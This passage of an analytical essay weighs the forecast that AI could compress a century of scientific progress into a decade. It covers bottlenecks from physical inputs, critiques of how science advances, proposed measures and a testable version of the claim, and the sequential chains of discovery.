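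A sceptic can object that this counts the same benefit twice. Planning an experiment better is one of the main ways thinking replaces equipment, so a sound estimate of the elasticity would already include it. The reply then amounts to a claim that the true elasticity is higher than 0.5. That may be right, since no human laboratory could ever spend a thousand years planning an experiment, but there is no evidence from which to calculate how much such planning would help.

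Investment is a more definite way to raise the limit. Once thinking is abundant, doubling physical inputs, such as laboratories, doubles research effort. Benjamin Jones's figures already include part of this effect, because he lets laboratories spend their savings from cheaper thinking on other inputs. If the 70% of the budget that now pays for thinking went into physical inputs at today's prices, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 3.3-fold to 11-fold, and the speed-up from 2.5-fold to about sixfold. One laboratory could easily make this change, but if all of them tried at once, equipment prices and technicians' wages would rise.

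Going further would take new wealth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which AI raises a company's revenue or a country's output, which pays for more computing power and data. AI companies already benefit from the company-level loop, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop through the whole economy to be slower. Meeting the 620-fold requirement at an elasticity of 0.5 would mean increasing the world's research equipment, and the labour to run it, about 190-fold in ten years, or by almost 70% a year.

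MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could make such growth possible. They say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but they expect AI to improve them quickly. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. A robot at that price that could do the job of a manual worker paid $50,000 a year, and do it almost around the clock, would pay for itself in less than six months. In a more cautious example, automated factories that build more factories double in number about every two and a half years.

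If research equipment doubled every two and a half years from the start, and the elasticity were 0.5, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation would give about 42 years of progress in ten. If it doubled every six months, the limit on equipment would hardly matter. Even then, the fast growth could begin only after robots had become good enough to build and run laboratories, and AI that replaces only the thinking in research would not make them that good immediately.

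Proponents' remaining reply is that the slowest field does not determine the average rate of progress across fields. Benjamin Jones answers with what he calls a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. For example, a long and healthy life requires treatments for cancer, heart disease and dementia, and a perfect cure for one would still leave people at risk from the other two.

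MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of this in a footnote, noting that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy as it becomes more productive. American farming has shrunk in this way to less than 1% of the country's output, so another great advance in farming would add little to the total. If the economists are right about weak links, a century's worth of theorems, software and simulations could therefore still arrive in ten years, but a century's worth of TFP growth could not unless the slow sectors sped up as well.

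## The view that the phrase misrepresents how science advances

Economists who expect slow steps to limit the speed-up still treat progress as a quantity that grows with research effort. Other critics reject this view. Some think AI could multiply the amount of research without advancing science much, while others think the largest advances come from a kind of thinking that AI lacks.

### More papers without more understanding

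In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubted several promises, including a century of progress in a decade. The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure they could find. Their evidence includes work by Bloom and colleagues and the age of discoveries that win Nobel Prizes. About 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Either great discoveries have become rarer or the committees take longer to recognise them.

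Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that most of the slowdown comes from easy problems running out, because new fields such as molecular biology keep supplying more. They suspect that the rush to publish is partly to blame. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when too many appear, they fall back on the ones that everyone already cites, so few people notice an unusual idea. Universities also judge researchers by how much they publish, which favours safe projects. If AI makes papers easier to write, both problems get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to speed up publishing to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is at a toll booth.

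AI also introduces errors. Even before chatbots, researchers had misused machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a submission to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) advised against further incentives for scientists to adopt AI. They wanted the government to support work in areas where current AI methods don't apply.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it criticises predict something very different. This is a fair reply to part of the argument, since an AI researcher could read every paper in its field and has no career that depends on publishing. But people would still decide what it works on, and a million copies of one model might all overlook the same idea.

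In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, this kind of crowding would lower λ, the exponent for duplicated work, below the 0.75 they assume. The decade would still bring a century of progress with λ as low as about 0.25, assuming that thinking is the only input, that AI research effort grows fivefold a year as in their conservative scenario, and that β changes with λ so that the equation still fits past growth. With λ at 0.25, doubling the research effort would speed up progress by only 19%. The forecast could therefore hold even if much of the added effort were wasted, but it would fail if λ were negative, meaning that extra research holds science back. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this may be happening. Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that λ is unlikely to have been strongly negative in the past, because growth did not collapse as research expanded.

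Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about human understanding. They retell a story by the mathematician William Thurston, who proved the main theorems in a subject called foliations so quickly that other people left it. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and he had already proved the results that would earn the most credit. They fear that AI could do the same to many fields by solving their open problems before anyone has learned from working on them.

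They accept that this matters less where people mainly want a practical result, such as a weather forecast. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite possibility that AI might develop mathematics it cannot explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding would only slow it down. If AI can build on its own results, the loss of human understanding changes what "progress" means but need not slow it. Progress does slow if people have to follow each step before taking the next, because they would need as long to learn as they do now.

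### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied to Amodei in March 2025 in *The Einstein AI model*. He predicted that present trends would lead to "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. Wolf had excelled at exams but then found he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same sort of student. They test their models on very hard questions with known answers, while Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything a model of his day would have learned from.

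Wolf and Amodei both think that one or two discoveries a year account for most of the progress that matters, and both cite CRISPR. Amodei attributes the long delay in using it to edit genes to a shortage of talented researchers. Wolf thinks somebody had to wonder whether a bacterial immune system could be used for something else, which a million obedient students might never do. The CRISPR-like system that Anthropic's agents found offers a test, because either an AI or a person could be the first to suggest a use for it.

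In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the argument more formally by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises, induction is finding a general rule in many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for puzzling facts, which are often few. When Einstein developed general relativity, there was too little data for any statistical pattern to suggest it. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have derived the theory's consequences from Einstein's premises but could not have thought of the premises.

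Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics by whether they supply a new solution, a new equation or a new mathematical framework, such as calculus. They list examples of solutions and equations that AI has found, but put a question mark under frameworks.

A defender can answer that hardly any human researchers overturn a field either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with the whole research workforce, most of which answers questions that other people have asked. People could also keep supplying the questions. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result from February 2026 in which people identified the problem and an OpenAI model simplified and generalised the formula. But choosing questions could then become one of the slow steps that limit everything else, and faster work within existing theories would use up their good problems sooner. Wolf's objection therefore contradicts the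 claimed speed-up if a century of progress has to include its revolutions, but it is compatible with a large burst of ordinary science.

### Models that know only old texts

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shares some of Wolf's doubts about current systems. He says that proving a conjecture is not enough and that AI needs to come up with groundbreaking ones (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). In February 2026 he proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing models in this way on known breakthroughs in general.

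Independent researchers have tried small versions. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a *Nature* report on them. Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900, then described to it experiments that classical physics could not explain. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped lead Einstein to general relativity. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of the model's answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The model did not develop the suggestion, and it mostly failed. Its answers often imitated the style of old physics books but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

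Hla's model had 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* By common estimates, GPT-4 was about 300 times as large in 2023. Hla's result is therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same knowledge, and there may not be enough digitised text from before 1911 to train such a model.

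Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, from texts published before 1931. They say the way such models are built keeps out knowledge of later events. But Zhang reports that theirs could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents carry wrong dates and digitised collections contain mistakes. Such a leak would make a successful rediscovery hard to trust. Levine and colleagues also showed models of this type a few short computer programs in Python. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models wrote some correct new programs, although their training texts came from before digital computers. The models did generalise beyond what they had seen, but writing these programs is far from producing a new theory of gravity.

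The test is also harder than the forecast requires. Thousands of physicists knew in 1911 what Einstein knew, and nearly all of them would have failed it. Passing would be strong evidence against Wolf, but an AI might fail and still be a better researcher than most people.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that accurate predictions can lead researchers to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' motions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their paths. The theory that replaced theirs was simpler but at first no more accurate. AI might similarly let researchers in many fields make accurate predictions without replacing a bad theory.

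Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has also found the underlying law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet and looked for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass and not on distance.

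*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model began with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When they also limited the model's input to the two most recent positions, they could read the gravitational force off its internal activity almost perfectly. With 100 positions as input, the model instead computed the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler had, and its predictions were more accurate. A developer selecting only for accuracy would therefore have chosen the version that represented gravity less well.

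These results weaken the idea that AI cannot represent physical laws, but they don't show AI discovering one. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's laws require no more, and they had to know about force to look for it. Both experiments used small models trained for one purpose. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said his team had asked only whether AI had yet made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether it could.

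### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence against Wolf comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching through possibilities, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Results the following autumn, such as the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, settled harder problems. Wolf's 2025 statement that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date.

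Wolf's main claim is harder to refute. He wrote at the time that AI would soon find proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and that these would not count as the breakthroughs he meant. Fortune (2025) reports his comparison with Go, in which inventing the game is a greater feat than mastering it. People had posed both Erdős's conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem. The writer Ian Leslie complains that sceptics redefine reasoning whenever AI succeeds at it, but this does not apply to Wolf, who set his standard in advance. Leslie also criticises enthusiasts who answer every gap with "not yet", which nobody can disprove.

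Still, answering a question and inventing a concept are less distinct than Wolf suggests, since hard proofs often need new concepts. If AI can invent small ones, Zahavy's claim that it cannot make the jump at all looks too strong, at least for mathematics. Physics may be different, because a new physical principle may look wrong for years before an experiment supports it, whereas a mathematician can check straight away whether a new definition helps to prove a theorem.

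### Learning that happens outside laboratories

Much of what changed in the past century, such as the end of the European empires, did not come from research. Even in medicine, some gains came from changes in behaviour. Researchers had shown by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, but the share of American adults who smoke did not fall by half until the 2000s. Governments had to tax and restrict tobacco, and people had to stop regarding smoking as normal.

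Research itself depends on this kind of learning. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most scientific communities took decades to learn to use even simple statistics responsibly. The physicist's blog post *Science slow down* (2025) draws on a programme that examined technical challenges facing part of the US government. The physicist came away thinking that some supposed problems of science and engineering are really human or sociological ones, which more inventions would not solve.

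MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept nearly all of this, because their forecast covers only knowledge and technology, and their warning depends on institutions lagging behind. The objection therefore applies mainly to the phrase "a century of progress", which suggests a hundred years of moral and political change as well. MacAskill hopes AI will improve how people deliberate, and that might help with some of this change, but people would still need time to live under new arrangements and find out which ones they can accept.

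The objection affects the size of the speed-up only if progress is measured by total factor productivity (TFP), because Epoch AI estimates that much of TFP growth comes from outside research. A century's worth of TFP growth in ten years would then require firms to learn faster too, or laboratories to make up for what firms had not yet learned.

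## How a century of progress could be measured and the claim tested

Because science and the economy could advance at such different rates, a fair test needs a measure that both sides accept beforehand. The table lists six candidate measures and the result the claim would require on each.

| Measure | A century in ten years would amount to | When people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | A 3.5-fold rise | A year or two after the decade |
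| Major discoveries in biology | About 100, by Amodei's count | Often decades later |
| Expert judgement | Results that specialists equate with a past century | Soon after the decade |
| Life expectancy | 35 more years, at the twentieth century's pace | Every year |
| Price of solar panels | A fall of about 50,000-fold, at the pace since 1976 | Every year |
| Highly disruptive papers | Ten times the usual number each year | Five years after publication |

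### Why TFP can miss a fast-moving field

Governments publish figures for total factor productivity (TFP) regularly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have said what rate they count as ordinary. But an invention affects TFP only once firms use it, and statisticians struggle to value entirely new products. TFP can also miss very fast progress in one field, because the field may shrink as a share of the economy.

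Suppose that 10 of an economy's 100 workers write software, the other 90 provide everything else, and people want a fixed amount of each. If programmers become ten times as productive, the economy needs only one of them, or 91 workers in all, so overall productivity rises by about 10%. Software now employs only about 1% of workers, so another tenfold improvement adds just 1%, and a third adds 0.1%. After this thousandfold improvement in software, overall productivity is up by 11%, and further advances can add almost nothing. If software had kept its original 10% weight, the same improvement would have counted as a doubling of overall productivity.

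In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), yet they argue that mathematics, computing and simulation could produce that progress. These fields could raise TFP that much if people bought far more of whatever became cheap, as they have with computing power, or if advances in the fields made other industries more productive. Otherwise, a century of progress in a few fields would barely raise TFP.

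### Counting discoveries

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has tried counting discoveries directly. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) uses public records from mathematics, computer security and algorithm design to look for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026.

Famous lists of open problems are usually too short to measure a tenfold speed-up over a decade. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians settled 13 of the 101 problems on a list kept by Ben Green, or just under two a year. At ten times that rate, they would finish the list in less than five years, before the decade was half over. The seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, are an even smaller sample. When METR published its counts in August 2026, people had solved one of them in 26 years. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the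 Riemann hypothesis in November, but three solutions are too few to calculate a reliable speed-up factor.

Longer lists give more data, but the items on them vary in importance. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Across all software, according to figures METR quotes, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. The gap may narrow, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

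Paper counts are an even weaker measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main online archive for mathematics nearly doubled between January and July 2026. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that papers on the archive contained more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because papers had more authors.

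METR notes that no single number measures most scientists' work. The exceptions tend to be problems whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest for AI developers to train their systems on. An average of the available counts would therefore probably overstate the speed-up for science as a whole. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because public records omit discoveries that AI companies keep to themselves.

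### Asking specialists

Specialists can judge importance as well as quantity, but they have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give an 80-year estimate for AlphaFold, put the work at 300 billion research-hours. Over 80 years, that would occupy almost two million people full time, or about a fifth of the world's researchers, and nobody would have paid for it. The estimate is closer to a measure of the labor required than to a date by which scientists would otherwise have had the structures.

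Forecasts avoid hindsight, but they may not estimate how long research would take without AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within a year. But the experts were asked what AI would do, not when people would have solved the problem unaided, so their forecasts don't show that the proof was worth a decade or more of ordinary progress. The experts also disagreed widely, with differences between them accounting for about half of the variation in forecasts across the survey.

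A panel could compare the decade's results with those of a real past period instead of an imagined future. Its members would still tend to remember old triumphs better than routine work, but organisers could check for this bias by first asking them to rate some ordinary decades.

### Lives and prices

Life expectancy and energy prices measure what people ultimately want from research, but both also change for other reasons. American life expectancy fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021, even though medical knowledge grew.

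The price of solar panels would be a poor measure of a century of progress. The price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Another century at that pace would cut it about 50,000-fold, and a panel would cost a fraction of a cent, less than the glass in it. Ordinary progress could not achieve that in a hundred years, so AI's failure to achieve it in ten would be weak evidence against the claim. The price also falls by about a fifth each time total installed capacity doubles, so the effect of a building boom could be mistaken for a research breakthrough.

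Costs that change more slowly would make a better test. METR points to a Santa Fe Institute database of 66 technologies. Its cost records end in 2013, so they show how fast costs changed before modern AI.

### Disruptiveness and the dispute over it

Some researchers use citations to measure how far a paper changes its field. If a discovery replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing what it was built on. The disruption index, or CD index, turns this into a number:

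CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and ten cite only its references, the index is (8 − 2) ÷ (8 + 2 + 10), or 0.3.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Park, Leahey and Funk reported that average disruptiveness had fallen by between 79% and 100%, depending on the field, over periods of 30 to 65 years. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced the decline to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 for disruptiveness if anyone cites it, and such records were more common in the early years. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the published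 charts. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. Without the papers that scored exactly 1, the decline in science almost disappeared, and the decline in patents shrank substantially.

A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), adjusts for records without references and still finds a decline. By 1969, the average disruptiveness score of papers was about 0.013 below its level at the start of the series. This decline is statistically significant, but a missing reference list alone raises a score by 0.69.

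A separate problem is that longer reference lists tend to lower the score, according to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). The more references a paper has, the more later papers will cite at least one of them. If doubling the list in the example raised R from 10 to 30, the score would halve to 0.15, although the discovery was the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that changes in citation habits distort the trend further.

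Researchers could use AI to lengthen reference lists with almost no effort, so the average score might fall even as science sped up. The usual version of the index also counts citations over five calendar years. If research ran ten times as fast, those five years would contain fifty years' worth of later work, making scores hard to compare with older ones.

### Whether the forecast could fail

Four features of the century claim might let forecasters explain away any result, which would make it a weak prediction. Some of these features apply to MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the claim, and others to Amodei's.

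Nobody can observe the century that would have happened without AI. This matters little for MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they fix the ordinary pace of progress at 1.25% TFP growth a year. If progress without AI would have been slower, their standard is stricter than necessary. The missing comparison is a bigger problem for Amodei, who compares AI's results with what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100 years. After the decade, people could disagree about whether a cure would otherwise have come in 2060 or 2150, so the number of years can't be tested. His list of diseases can still be tested, because doctors will be able to tell whether they can prevent Alzheimer's.

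The decade's start date depends on a threshold that people will dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade soon after research parity, which they describe both as AI contributing as much research effort as people do and as AI being able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. AI could meet one description years before the other. For example, a vast number of AI mathematicians and programmers might match the world's researchers in total effort but still be unable to plan a field study. Amodei's "powerful AI" is also hard to date, because people will argue over whether a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, even if they can count its copies. His November 2026 statement to investors is easier to test, because its decade starts on the date of the statement and ends in November 2036.

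MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a delay between extra research effort and new technology but don't limit its length, so someone defending their forecast could keep postponing the decade in which the progress is due. Amodei allows no extra time, because his five to ten years already include the slow start he expects.

Success in one field can make up for failure in another. This is the most serious problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who say that a century of progress could arrive with no advance in medicine. Unless someone fixes the weight of each field beforehand, a defender could emphasise whichever fields did best. Under Amodei's claim, progress in mathematics could not make up for a failure in medicine, though words such as "most" leave room for argument about how many diseases count.

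MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is also conditional, so it could not be tested if developers agreed to slow down. It claims only that the predicted outcome is more likely than not, so a single failure would not disprove it.

### A forecasting question with a clear answer

A small study of AI progress shows how to remove much of this ambiguity. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. They asked whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold speed-up.

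The unit was effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. Doubling the computing power and using algorithms that need half as much of it for the same result increases effective compute fourfold. In the question, a hypothetical panel of experts would compare very different models by judging their relative economic value.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked what probability participants would give if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this evidence would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups. Bengio and colleagues cite the study in the *International AI Safety Report* and mention an increase to 18%, but that figure applies only to the superforecasters.

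The two groups remained far apart on what would follow. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

The question has a fixed historical benchmark, a defined quantity and a deadline. The last two-year period that could qualify begins in January 2027. The question's weakest part is its hypothetical panel. The written answers also suggest that some participants understood the terms differently. METR treats the probabilities as only suggestive because so few people took part.

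The probabilities may also be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed in December 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Researchers can already test for smaller accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, a steady trend did worse than one that sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress among those models was two to three times as fast. But several curves fitted about equally well, the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming,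 and the fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% increase on its main index, so the estimated size of a speed-up depends on the method even when the data are good.

### A testable version of the claim

A version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast that could fail might have these terms:

- Trigger. In blind comparisons across ten broad fields, specialists rate month-long research projects by AI at least as highly as those of working researchers in eight of the fields, counting only work that people can do remotely. The available computers can also run enough AI to match the world's ten million researchers.
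- Measure. Panels in each field compare ten years of results with past periods of 10 to 200 years and choose the closest match. They count only proofs, working devices, treatments that have passed trials and other tested results. Each field has equal weight and can score at most 200 years.
- Window. Ten consecutive years.
- Allowed lag. The window opens no more than three years after the trigger.
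- Result against the claim. The average score is below 50 years.

The trigger will be the hardest part to agree on. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking AI's role in AI research with several kinds of evidence, such as controlled comparisons with people, how researchers spend their time and the share of spending that goes to computing. They argue that no single measure is enough. Similar records from other fields would help show whether AI that passed the blind comparisons was actually doing the research.

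The cap limits how much strong fields can make up for weak ones. If two fields scored 200 years and the other eight advanced at their ordinary pace, the average would be 48 years and the claim would fail. An average between 50 and 100 years would fall short of a century but still mean progress had been at least five times as fast as usual.

Some evidence would be available before thirteen years had passed. In the conservative scenario, with thinking as 70% of research input and no new laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives almost five times the ordinary pace two years after parity and about nine times after three. If the panels found that the pace had less than doubled three years after the lag ended, that would be strong evidence against the equation.

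The economic version of the claim needs a separate test, perhaps with five more years for firms to adopt the results. Fifty years of ordinary growth would raise total factor productivity about 1.9-fold, so a smaller rise over the test period would count against this version.

The cancer death rate offers a simple check on Amodei's forecast. If the American rate fell no more in the decade after powerful AI arrived than it has since 1991, that decade would have brought only about thirty years of progress by this measure. Some new treatments might not have reached patients by then, but Amodei predicted that cancer would largely disappear, which could happen only if patients were receiving the treatments.

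A success would change more minds than a failure. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance to a century of progress in the decade, and another gives it 5%. The first person thinks success is twelve times as likely as the second does, but the second thinks failure is only about 2.4 times as likely as the first does (95% against 40%).

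## How much research has to be done in sequence

Some research has to wait for other research, however many people or machines are available. Amodei calls this serial dependence, because researchers need discovery A before they have the tools or knowledge to make discovery B. This limit differs from a shortage of equipment, which money can relieve. A second laboratory lets biologists run two experiments at once, but they still can't start an experiment whose design depends on a result they don't have.

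### The longest chain of required steps

A technology tree, familiar from strategy games, is a chart of which inventions lead to which. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to draw one for real technologies, with over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links between them. Some links are requirements. Forecasters could not warn people about approaching weather until the telegraph let messages travel faster than the weather. Other links are only inspirations. The Colt revolver led to an astronomer's camera and then to a French scientist's "photographic gun", which probably influenced Thomas Edison's movie camera, but someone could have invented the movie camera without the revolver.

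The minimum time for a project is the time taken by its slowest chain of required steps, which project planners call the critical path. Extra workers can speed up everything outside that chain without bringing the finishing date forward.

Suppose a century of progress includes a chain of 20 discoveries, each of which requires the one before. Each takes five years: four years of thinking and one year of experiment that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the thinking instant, each discovery still takes a year, so the chain takes 20 years instead of 100. Adding more AI researchers would not increase this fivefold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, each experiment would have to take only six months.

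All the discoveries of an ordinary century can arrive within a decade only if the unavoidable time along the longest chain of dependent steps adds up to ten years or less. Ten steps of a year each would just fit, and so would a hundred steps of five weeks. But not every discovery lies at the end of a long chain, so most could arrive within the decade even if those at the end of the longest chains did not.

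### Measurements of chain length

Mathematicians can measure chains more exactly than other scientists, because a complete proof states everything it relies on. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn a large body of published algebra into proofs that a computer can check. One of the main results, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, rests on a network of 30,298 definitions and theorems, in which the longest chain has 458 steps. But half of the items have at most two steps beneath them, and only about 5% have more than 169.

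If unlimited AI agents had built this network one layer at a time, with each layer taking equally long, they would have finished 95% of the items in the first 37% of the time, and the main theorem last. If scientific discoveries depend on one another in a similar way, a count of discoveries would show a large speed-up well before the most ambitious goals were reached.

A long chain of steps can be completed quickly if none of them requires an experiment. The Feit–Thompson theorem, another result in the project, has a chain of 430 steps. An earlier human team spent six years producing a computer-checked proof of it, while Nie and colleagues produced one, along with proofs of several other theorems, in about seven months. Both teams were translating published proofs, so we can infer little from the comparison about how fast AI could have discovered them.

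Nie and colleagues also tested how much parallel work helps. On one theorem, running up to ten agents at once cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a 4.2-fold speed-up, and used 46% more tokens. MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75 would predict a 5.6-fold speed-up from ten times as many researchers, though the agents were not all busy throughout. At least one agent ran for 7.6 hours, so adding agents could not have raised the speed-up above 6.8-fold unless that agent had worked faster or shared its task.

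Outside mathematics, researchers have to infer chains from citations. In *Order in Innovation*, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) traced references back from the regulatory approvals of eight vaccines through clinical trials, patents and papers. They treated the longest chain of citations behind each approval as its critical path. For Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the chain included early attempts at mRNA influenza vaccines, work on delivering mRNA inside fatty particles, and then the trials. For a smallpox vaccine, each step between early papers took 50 to 1,300 days, and steps closer to approval took about a year.

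A chain of twenty steps would take under three years at 50 days a step and 71 years at 1,300 days a step. These intervals include thinking, writing and waiting for publication as well as experiments, so they overstate the time that each step requires. Ho and colleagues also followed references for only three rounds, so they left out older work that the vaccines may have needed.

A citation is also weak evidence that one paper required another. *The Longest Path in the Price Model* (Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite, 2019) cites evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70% of the works they list. It also analyzes a standard mathematical model of how citation networks grow. In the model, the longest chain of citations grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, so going from one million papers to ten million adds about as many steps as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This suggests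 that ten times as much research would not need chains ten times as long, which gives some support to Amodei's view that a thousand years of progress in ten is easier to believe than a hundred years in one. But the model assigns references partly at random and partly by popularity, without regard to which earlier papers the new one needed.

Other studies report much shorter chains because they measure the shortest route between papers or the depth of a single topic. *Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (2009) found that the shortest route between two connected papers averaged six to eight steps and never exceeded 32. That route can skip steps that mattered, because an author may cite a famous old paper directly after learning its contents from a recent textbook. *Scientific X-ray* (2021) found that 99.9% of scientific topics hardly exceed a depth of six.

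The number of steps also depends on how finely one divides the work. In one part of the Feit–Thompson proof, the AI agents wrote eighty times as many definitions and theorems as the human team had. Cutting every step in two would double the count without adding any time. None of these studies measures how long the experiments along the chain would take if all the thinking were instant, which is the total that matters for the forecast.

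### How long CRISPR had to wait

If a discovery comes long after everything it requires was available, more or better researchers could have made it sooner. Amodei's example is the 25-year delay between finding CRISPR in bacteria and using it to edit genes.

The figure is about right, but the Japanese team that reported an odd pattern of repeated DNA in *E. coli* in 1987 did not know what it did. In 2005 three groups noticed that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses and other invaders, which suggested an immune system. They could see the match only because other scientists had since sequenced the genomes of many bacteria and viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that bacteria use the system to resist viruses. Researchers identified a missing component in 2011, showed in 2012 that they could program the system to cut chosen DNA, and edited human cells with it in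 early 2013.

So the 26 years included at least five further steps, one of which depended on progress in a separate technology. If each step had taken at least a year, gene editing could have been developed at most about five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would have required steps of about six months. Most of the avoidable delay came before 2005, when few people were interested in the repeats. Biologists learned in 2008 that the system targeted DNA, and the first programmable version came only four years later.

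Asterisk gives the hourglass as a more extreme example of slack. Hourglasses require blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. People already had water clocks and may not have wanted another way to measure time. A long gap can mean that an invention was hard to think of, that nobody needed it, or that earlier examples have not survived. AI systems doing research would remove only the first kind of delay.

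### Independent discoverers

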